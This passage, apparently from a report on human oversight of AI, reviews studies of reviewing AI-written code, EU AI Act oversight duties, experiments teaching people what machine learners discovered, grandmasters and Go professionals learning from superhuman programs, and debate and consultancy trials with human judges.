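The measurements for AI-written code are less clear-cut. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the evaluator METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, randomly assigning whether they could use AI for each task. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

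Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the measured slowdown is out of date. The developers' mistake may matter more for oversight, because people who misjudge how long their own work takes will find it hard to estimate how long a review will take.

Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time per pull request was 91% longer. If reviewers had spent all that time reading, their total load would have nearly quadrupled. Review time usually includes waiting, though, which could account for much of the increase. Teams that adopt AI early may also differ in other ways, since this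 wasn't an experiment.

Surveys suggest that some code gets no review. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, reported in January 2026 that 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Yet more than half of the practitioners who answered Rahman and colleagues said they would rely on thinking through the critical cases themselves. People may well believe they should do this but not have time.

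### What EU law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary coding agents.

The article lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They should understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a decision and to stop the system.

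An overseer can learn a system's limitations and judge its decisions without absorbing all of the model's reasoning. For example, a hiring system might score people with career gaps unreliably, which takes one sentence to explain. Judging whether the system scored a particular applicant unfairly takes longer, because the overseer has to read the application.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for that and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, but the rule doesn't specify how long they should take. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support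 could include enough time, though time isn't listed.

Under the Act's original timetable, the duty applies from 2 August 2026 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2026, an employer's hiring system would be covered under the original timetable but might not be under the proposed one.

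Naito observes that rules of this kind assume reviewers have enough capacity, however much output they have to approve. If one trained overseer has to approve 500 hiring decisions in an eight-hour day, each decision gets less than a minute. A court might decide that this isn't effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no numerical standard to compare it with.

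## Experiments that taught people what a machine had learned

A person can read an explanation and learn nothing from it. To find out whether an explanation teaches people anything, researchers can give one group examples of a task, give another group both examples and the explanation, and test both groups on new cases. If the second group does better, its members learned something from the explanation. The first group needs examples because people can learn a good deal from examples alone.

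Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed a standard of this kind in the 1980s. He used the term *ultra-strong machine learning* for a system that learns a task and then explains it well enough to improve people's own performance. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C$$

where *C* is people's average accuracy on new cases after studying only a set of examples, and *C_ex* is their average accuracy after studying an explanation of what the machine learned from those examples.

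If people get 70% of new cases right after studying examples and 85% with an explanation, the explanation's effect is +0.15. A negative effect means the explanation made people less accurate. In 2018, Muggleton, Schmid and others reported the first positive effect, in people who classified new cases better after seeing a logic program that a machine had learned.

### A disguised game

Ai and colleagues first ran trials with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm the middle-school pupils. So the researchers disguised the game as the *Island Game*, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island, or three territories with the same resource. Each winning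 set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but people don't easily notice this.

A program learned rules for winning that are stated in terms of *pairs*. A player has a pair if they hold two places in a winning set and the third is empty.

- To win in one move, complete a set.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
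- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that you can make the two-pair move after your opponent blocks it.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine others with the answers shown, then repeated the first 15, rotated or flipped. One group also got written and illustrated explanations during practice. Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

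The explanations helped people with positions they could win in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference to one-move wins. Scores on three-move wins fell after people saw the explanations (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the longer rule. One participant could have won immediately by completing an island, but moved to stop the opponent from completing a different one.

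### The cognitive window

To account for these results, Ai and colleagues propose a *cognitive window* with two limits. An explanation does harm if the learner has to search through too many possible rules to find the right one. It doesn't help if applying the rule takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it.

The first limit is the number of possible programs that a group of people can search through:

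$$B = m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here *n* is the largest number of clauses (if-then lines) that the group can learn, *m* is the number of templates for a clause, *p* is the number of basic terms, and *j* is the most conditions a clause can have. The Island Game has four templates, two terms and at most two conditions, so a clause can take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms, and picking the right one takes five bits. The two-move rule has two clauses, or 10 bits, and the three-move rule has seven, or 35 bits. Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe their strategies in writing, and estimated from the answers that online participants could learn two clauses and a small group of students four.

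For the second limit, they count the symbols a person has to keep in mind while working through a rule. For example, a noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. The one-move rule saves no work, because people would look for a winning move anyway.

The window fits all three results, but this is weak evidence for the window because Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on clauses from the same experiment. People can also play better than they can explain. Nobody described the three-move strategy well, but the online participants had chosen the right move in about half of the three-move positions they were asked to describe.

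The longer rule did harm, probably because people had trouble keeping the steps in mind while applying them to a position. Reading speed can't explain the harm, since at the rates in the previous section a person could take in 35 bits within a few seconds.

### Merging before sorting

If a rule is too long to learn at once, it might help to teach part of it first. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with two related tasks. In merging, people combined two rows of fruit, each in order of weight, into a single ordered row. In sorting, they put a jumbled row in order. The weights were hidden, so people had to compare fruits two at a time on a balance.

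Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a short reasoning test were close to average. Two groups learned merging first and two learned sorting first, and one group in each pair got explanations of merging. People who learned merging first were better at sorting in the final test (p = .001). The explanations made no significant difference to scores on either task.

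Ai and colleagues argue that knowing how to merge leaves fewer possible rules for sorting. With merging, the machine's sorting rule shrinks from five clauses to three, although the number of terms it draws on rises from six to eight. By a rough count, that reduces the rule from 13 bits to nine.

Everyone took the sorting test last, so the order of the lessons also affected how recently people had practised sorting. Those who learned merging first had just practised it, while the others had worked on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that recency could have contributed to the result.

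The explanations may still have changed how people sorted. In the group that learned merging first and got explanations, the number of people using something like quicksort, an efficient method that splits the items around a chosen one, rose from seven of 20 in practice to 13 in the test. Their quicksort-like answers also scored higher than the group's other answers. But Ai and colleagues looked at several sorting methods in each group and reported the most distinct changes, so this change could be a coincidence.

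### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, experts had to write templates for the explanations by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. Participants looked for a faulty gate in an electrical circuit and had to choose where to connect an extra power source first. The best first test splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a four-four split gives one bit of information, while a one-seven split gives about 0.54 bits.

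A learning program worked out this strategy. Two language models translated its code into English, another summarised the translations, and model judges scored the summaries. After looking for mistakes, the researchers chose from the top-scoring quarter of the summaries. One group of participants got these explanations, a second got short texts by an expert, and a third studied on its own. Everyone then answered 15 questions about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list, three kinds of problem for which the same strategy works.

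Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people and excluded six who took a very long time to answer the questions. Of the remaining 144, 40 had studied alone, 62 had the model-written explanations and 42 had the expert's. In preregistered tests, the groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = .32), water pipes (p = .85) or lists (p = .41). There could still be a modest benefit, because tests on groups of this size would often miss an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation.

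The researchers also separately analyzed the 56 people who did well on their first question. On circuits, those with the expert's text beat those who had studied alone by about one standard deviation (p = .046). They also beat those with the model-written text (p = .038), who did no better than those who had studied alone. This is a reason to run another trial, but it isn't strong evidence, because the researchers divided people up in several ways after the main tests and the 56 people were spread over three groups.

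Ai and colleagues blame the length and complexity of the model-written explanations. For the last lesson, the expert's text has 38 words and takes about 10 seconds to read at average speed, while the model's has about 320 words and takes about 80 seconds. The advice in both is to choose the most balanced split. Readers of the model's text also have to keep track of made-up names for four tools, such as the "Circuit Divider".

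One of the model-written explanations also seems to be wrong. It picks out the gates that get their power only from the test point, whereas the correct rule for the second lesson picks out the gates whose power can flow only through it. Both rules divide the gates at the same place in a simple chain, but they can differ when a circuit has a bypass, and the second lesson included one. So this explanation might not have helped even if it had been short.

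The model judges' scores were a poor guide to what would teach people. The judges rated the model-written explanations above the hand-written templates from the Island Game and sorting trials, and marked the templates down for lacking context and depth. One explanation that Ai and colleagues did not use in the trial had a basic error, yet the judges gave it scores of 8, 6 and 9. The model-written explanations came from models available in early 2025. Newer models may well write better ones, but someone would still have to test them on people.

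### Learning when to rely on an AI

An overseer could learn where an AI model tends to go wrong instead of how it solves a task. Examples are one way to teach this, and researchers had already used computers to choose examples for people learning to classify images. In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) taught people to classify subjects such as butterflies and seabed species, picking each new image based on the person's answers so far. In *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) added explanations of which features mattered and reported that this made teaching faster.

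In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) applied the idea to trust in an AI. They assume that a person starts with some rule for when to rely on the AI and overrides it in cases that resemble a teaching example. Their method adds one example at a time, always the one that would reduce the person's errors most. If the right choice is the same in every case an example applies to, the method achieves at least 63% of the error reduction that the best possible set of the same size would.

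That guarantee assumes the teacher knows the learner's own pattern of errors. In a simulation with 30 examples, learners ended up 6.4 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy when the teacher knew this pattern, and 13.5 points short when it didn't. Without teaching, they were 16.7 points short.

In their test with people, Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI that answered questions about short passages. The questions covered 11 topics, and the AI was always right on some and always wrong on the others. Participants went through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, compared two contrasting cases, and wrote down a lesson. They then got 15 new questions, and for each they could answer it themselves or let the AI answer without seeing what it would say.

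Each of the three groups had 50 people. The second group learned from examples chosen with LIME, an older method that ranks words by their influence on a prediction. The third got no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Average score | Taught with the new method | Taught with LIME | Untaught, saw the AI's answer |
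|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| When they answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| When they let the AI answer | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

Teaching helped people recognise questions they could answer better than the AI, but they still handed it many questions that it got wrong. Overall, the taught people did about as well as untaught people who could see the AI's answer. No untaught group worked without seeing that answer, so it is hard to tell how much the teaching helped.

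Mozannar and colleagues found that 25 of the 50 people taught with the new method had written accurate lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Those 25 scored nine points higher than the other 25. Some of that difference may be due to ability or effort, since people who write accurate lessons may also be better at answering the questions.

Someone who already knew the topics would need only 11 bits, one per topic, to learn where this AI failed. Half the participants didn't work it out in a session of about 20 minutes. Many of the lessons they drew were too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. A real model's errors would rarely follow such neat boundaries. Mozannar and colleagues first considered using a real question-answering model, but found only a few small regions where it tended to fail.

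### Predicting a model from its explanation

A third line of research tests whether people can predict what a model will do. Researchers call this *simulatability*. The model doesn't have to be right, since a person who correctly predicts a wrong answer has still learned something about the model.

Isaac Lage and others (2019) had people work through small sets of if-then rules. More complicated rules slowed them down, and newly defined concepts slowed them more than repeated terms did. This fits with the sorting trial, where learning merging beforehand helped. A new concept may save effort later, but the reader has to learn it first.

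Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used two tests, described in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). In *forward simulation*, people predict a model's output from an input and an explanation. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict what the model will do if the input changes. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in only a couple of settings. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

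Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who saw a model's estimates of apartment prices. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants could see how it calculated the price. People predicted the model's estimates best when it used two features and they could see the calculation. But seeing the calculation made them worse at catching the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This is a serious problem for overseers, who usually read explanations to catch mistakes.

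More recent studies use language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict yes-or-no answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of this increase in confidence might come from having a second look, because no group answered twice without an explanation.

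Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches helped someone predict GPT-4's answer about whether students were guaranteed lunch. In other cases, plausible details led people to change correct predictions to wrong ones. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

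Many researchers now use a language model in place of the human predictor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without, and measures the benefit as the difference in their accuracy. *ConSim* (2025) gives explanations to the predictor at the start but withholds them during the final test, because an explanation of the new case could reveal the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) finds that fluent explanations don't necessarily improve a model's predictions.

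These tests are cheap, but the results may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model judge and about 15 for a stronger one, compared with two for the volunteers. The model judges answered a larger set of questions and could decline to guess, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But on the questions that people also answered, the model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* adds that a language model can predict the answer without using the explanation.

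### Small rules and short sessions

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less and tested people immediately, so they can't show what people would remember a week later or could learn from a month of study. Most participants were online workers or students with no special knowledge of the task. Professional overseers might benefit more, as the participants who started out strong in the circuit trial may have, or they might benefit less because they already know what is in the explanation.

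The rules were also tiny compared with anything a language model does. The longest rule in the Island Game has seven clauses, and that was too much for many people. Extrapolating from this to a million-line program would be risky in either direction, because difficulty depends on how much is new to the reader as well as on size. A programmer who knows the old version of Bun can follow a huge change with little new to learn.

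People who don't learn a rule may still be able to check a particular answer. Someone who never learns the three-move strategy can confirm a claimed win in the Island Game by playing out the opponent's replies. The trials measured how well people chose their own moves, so they don't show how often people would make mistakes when checking a claimed win.

The machines in the teaching experiments had learned things that people already understood. Programmers knew about merging and sorting long before the experiments, and anyone can look up a strategy for noughts and crosses. That is why an expert could explain circuits clearly in 38 words. If a model found a method that nobody understood, no expert could write such a short explanation or notice that the model's own explanation had the rule backwards.

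## What chess and Go experts have learned from superhuman programs

Chess and Go players have spent years learning from programs whose best moves no expert could explain at first. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, became stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself.

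In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers could read many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts unfamiliar to humans and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

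### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues assume that an idea corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, meaning that some weighted sum of these numbers is higher when the idea is at work. They call these ideas "concepts", but in learning theory a concept is a yes-or-no rule, so this section uses "idea" instead.

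They looked for ideas that explain a plan of several moves:

1. Go through AlphaZero's games and keep the positions where two versions of the program prefer different moves. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions probably need something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. Compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers with continuations that it rates as worse.
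3. Find a direction that uses few of the internal numbers and gives the preferred continuation a higher total at every step. If the plan is to avoid something, the total should be lower instead.

Other positions that fit the same direction then serve as puzzles, with AlphaZero's continuation as the solution.

Many directions found this way are no use for teaching, because they describe ideas people already know or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. The first was *teachability*, whether another network can learn the idea from examples. For each idea, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the puzzles. It trained on some of the puzzles and was tested on the rest. For comparison, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a stronger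 player might help a little. This filter removed 97.6% of the ideas.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns matched it more closely than the grandmasters' did, regardless of how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions.

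Schut and colleagues don't say how many ideas they started with, but for every 10,000 ideas, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 would pass both. They tested 13 ideas on people.

### Four grandmasters

All four players hold or have held a world championship title. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. They got no descriptions of the ideas or labels showing which puzzles belonged together. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists two hours for the first test, one for study and two for the final test.

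| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the same square. White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and is better because the pawn advance has exposed Black's king. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before studying the solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

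Nobody has stated exactly what these puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the idea as using tactical threats to reach long-term goals, and warn that their description may not fully capture it. So the grandmaster seems to have partly absorbed an idea that neither teacher nor student could put into words. (Researchers have also tried inventing new words for a model's concepts, as "What people can take from reports on a model's internal workings" describes.)

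The gain is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and with a total gain of 11 puzzles, that split implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain might still be statistically significant, but a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

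The study also had no control group of players, who could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as the comparison networks did. If that group had improved just as much, the likely cause would be practice, or learning to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players may have learned to look for strange moves, but think this less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ones. They call the study a proof of concept.

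### Ideas that the filter removed

All 13 ideas had passed the teachability filter, so the grandmasters' results don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn. The filter may have removed some ideas that no person could learn from examples. Those ideas matter most for oversight, because a model will use an idea whether or not people can learn it.

The 97.6% isn't an estimate of that share either. Some of the removed ideas may have been familiar, and others may have come from chance features of a single position. Schut and colleagues also attribute the whole figure to their rule for choosing a student that doesn't know the idea. They don't report separately how many ideas a suitable student tried and failed to learn.

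A network is also an imperfect substitute for a human student. The student networks had the same design as their teacher and had already done part of its training. They could go through the same puzzles 50 times, which a grandmaster with an hour to study could not. The 2023 version of the paper warns that teaching a network may differ from teaching a person, and describes an idea that one grandmaster failed to learn. The filter could also wrongly remove ideas that people could learn with a different kind of lesson.

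Evidence from another chess network suggests that some of its knowledge may be hard to express in familiar terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength. Schut and colleagues took their ideas from late layers of AlphaZero, so they may have been looking where human concepts are least useful. Still, low accuracy in detecting familiar concepts doesn't prove that people couldn't learn the unfamiliar ones.

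### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people and a much longer period. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Professionals mostly play each other, so their win rates can't show whether they are all improving. A superhuman program can provide a fixed standard.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, defined the *Human-AI Gap* for each move as

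$$\Delta = V(\text{position after the program's move}) - V(\text{position after the player's move})$$

where *V* is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move gives a 60% chance and the player's gives 57%, the gap is three percentage points. They calculated it for 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. The average gap was 3.5 points and the median was 1.7, so a minority of moves did much of the damage.

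A larger study by Shin and others, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), covers 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It makes the same comparison but reverses the scale, so a higher score means a better move. Decision quality was almost flat for 66 years, then rose after 2016–17. Superhuman programs are the most likely explanation because quality had changed so little before then, although other things also changed in professional Go around that time.

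One weakness is that the moves are graded by a program. Its ratings are probably reliable, because the programs are so much stronger than people, but a player who copies the program's moves gets a good score whether or not she understands them.

### Memorised moves or general skill

The 2023 study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, the part that players can most easily memorise. It finds that moves new to the professional record became more common after 2016 and became associated with better decisions. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because players may have learned those moves from a program at home. Players also improved on moves that differed from the program's choice, which is harder to explain by copying, though some of these could be the program's second choice.

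In a newer study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) followed professional games well beyond the opening. They analysed about 150 games for each four-year period from 1980 to 2026 and measured what they call *tension*, which is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and depend on each other. To calculate it, they placed an extra stone at random and used a program to predict how the ownership of each group of stones and each contested area would change. Groups and areas count as more strongly linked if they are close together and their ownership changes a lot.

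Professionals who played after 2016 sustained more tension than those who played before, including in the middle of the game. The change in style therefore extends beyond memorised openings, because an opponent's choices soon lead to positions the player has never studied.

Tension alone doesn't show that players became more skilful in the middle game, because it is highest in games between beginners, who start fights everywhere, and random moves also produce a lot of it. Cerioli and colleagues separate these cases by how far apart successive moves are and how many stones players capture. On those measures, recent professionals are closer to strong programs than to beginners. But professionals' error rates still rise as fights build up, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Players have apparently learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well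 as the programs do.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high, so AlphaGo can't have started the rise, which began eight years before its match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier, weaker Go programs, which had begun to improve quickly around 2006. They also cite a finding that players were converging on fewer patterns, which suggests that imitation explains part of the change.

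The best reading of the evidence is that professionals gained some skill that carries over to new positions, and also memorised a good deal.

### Seeing moves or asking about them

After AlphaGo's match in March 2016, professionals could study its moves but couldn't use it to analyze other positions. From October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero let players enter any position, see the estimated chance of winning, try the move they would have played, and see the program's response.

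Shin, Kim and Kim found no meaningful improvement among Go players in the 19 months when they had only AlphaGo's moves to study, but players did improve after the open-source programs came out. They conclude that people need to see an AI's reasoning process to learn from it.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Players may have needed more than 19 months to make use of AlphaGo's ideas. The open-source programs also gave everyone an opponent to practise against and an unlimited supply of examples. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

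"Reasoning process" also has a limited meaning here, because the programs show estimates and likely continuations but not why a move is good. Still, a learner can ask what would happen if she played a different move, so she can choose examples that target her own mistakes. A fixed collection of games can't adapt to her in this way. The grandmasters in the chess study couldn't ask such questions, and Schut and colleagues suggest letting future participants do so.

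Newer models can also explain their moves in English. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that this could speed up human learning. That is worth testing before anyone relies on it, because in the trials with novices, fluent explanations of circuits didn't help more than studying alone.

### Years of study and minutes to decide

The grandmasters had an hour to study 12 to 16 puzzles, or 15 to 20 minutes for each idea. Afterwards, they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. They were among the top 0.004% of ranked players, so they already knew almost everything else they needed. Go professionals took months or years to improve measurably, and many trained with programs every day.

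An overseer with 15 minutes to review a pull request therefore can't expect to learn an unfamiliar method while deciding whether to approve the change, but she could learn it beforehand. Twenty minutes of study is worthwhile if the same idea comes up in hundreds of later decisions, and one good lesson can serve many overseers. This works best if the model's methods stay the same for long enough. Unlike the rules of Go, those methods may change, because a developer may replace the model with one that solves the same task differently.

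Even after seeing the solution, one grandmaster called an AlphaZero plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Such a plan is easier to follow than to find. But to be sure it is the best one, a player would have to consider every reasonable reply and every alternative, so she still relies partly on the program.

Chess and Go players have good reason to rely on the programs' judgment, because the programs beat the best human players. The chess study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. An overseer can't use that standard, because her job is to catch the model's mistakes. If she learns to predict the model's decisions perfectly but has no independent way to judge them, she will approve the wrong ones too.

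## Experiments with human judges of AI arguments

An overseer who can't judge a model's answers unaided might do better after seeing arguments about them. To test this, researchers choose questions whose answers they know, give judges arguments written by people or models, and count the correct verdicts. Many of these trials compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

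### Arguing about a story

The early trials used reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice set about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A story of that length takes about 21 minutes to read at average speed. A judge who has less time, or no access to the story, depends on what others tell her about it.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, using up to 500 characters and one to three short quotes per argument. Judges did better with the quotes than with the story alone, but no better when they also saw the arguments. The writers didn't respond to each other's arguments, which may have made it harder for judges to tell which was wrong. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help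 Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore had writers add rebuttals, but these didn't help either.

The next trials hid the story from the judge altogether. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recruited mostly members of a university debate team, who argued with each other and revealed short quotes from the story that software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate, and each extra round slightly lowered her score. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters.

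| Trial | Judges | What they could read | Limit | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | Story, quotes, arguments | 90 seconds | Story only: 62.5–70.2%; with quotes: 72.3–74.0%; with quotes and arguments: 67.7–71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | Story, quotes, arguments, rebuttals | 5 minutes per verdict | Story and quotes: 74.8%; with arguments and rebuttals: 72.2% |
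| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also debated | Arguments and quotes | Judge's choice, about 1,000 words on average | Debate: 84%; consultancy: 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Arguments and quotes | 900 words | Debate: 88%; consultancy: 78%; question only: 60% |

The ranges in the first row depend on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. In the second trial, judges could also decline to answer, and did so about 7% of the time.

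Debate's ten-point lead in the last two trials is partly due to the kind of consultant it was compared with. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case. A real assistant normally argues for its own answer, an arrangement called *open consultancy*. If it is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 90%.

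The skill of the debaters also matters. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of people to make the arguments, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues had a later version of GPT-4 write each argument 16 times and used the most persuasive one. In their tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, because a more persuasive debater arguing for the wrong answer also faces a more persuasive opponent.

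In all four trials, though, the debaters' advantage was that they had read a story that the judge could have read in about 21 minutes. A genuine quote can settle a dispute about such a story because the judge understands the quote as soon as she sees it. She might not follow reasoning that uses an unfamiliar method in law or mathematics, even with every page in front of her. A short story also cannot contain an enormous argument whose flaw neither debater can find (see "How little a debate judge has to read"). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 instead of stories, but the judges still could not see the scientific articles.

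### Judging a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do better than open consultancy. They wrote two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, so that few participants would know the answers. A model's answers were right for three quarters of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct.

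In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no other sources. Half of them first read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. Some also knew they could earn a bonus for good questioning, but this made no significant difference.

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answer every time. People who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference in improvement between the two groups was not statistically significant.

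Each person had one question that the model had got wrong. People answered 72 of these 192 correctly, but they also got about 100 of the other 576 wrong, where the model had been right. Not all of the 72 correct answers showed skill at finding the model's errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed that the model had contradicted itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

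People moved towards the model's original answer whether or not it was right. On average, the odds they gave it rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. People who read arguments for both sides moved less, and they were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs another trial, but it concerns the cases where an overseer most needs help.

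The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
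| The same, plus GPT-4's list of points to check | 73% |
| Ten people with online research only | 73% |

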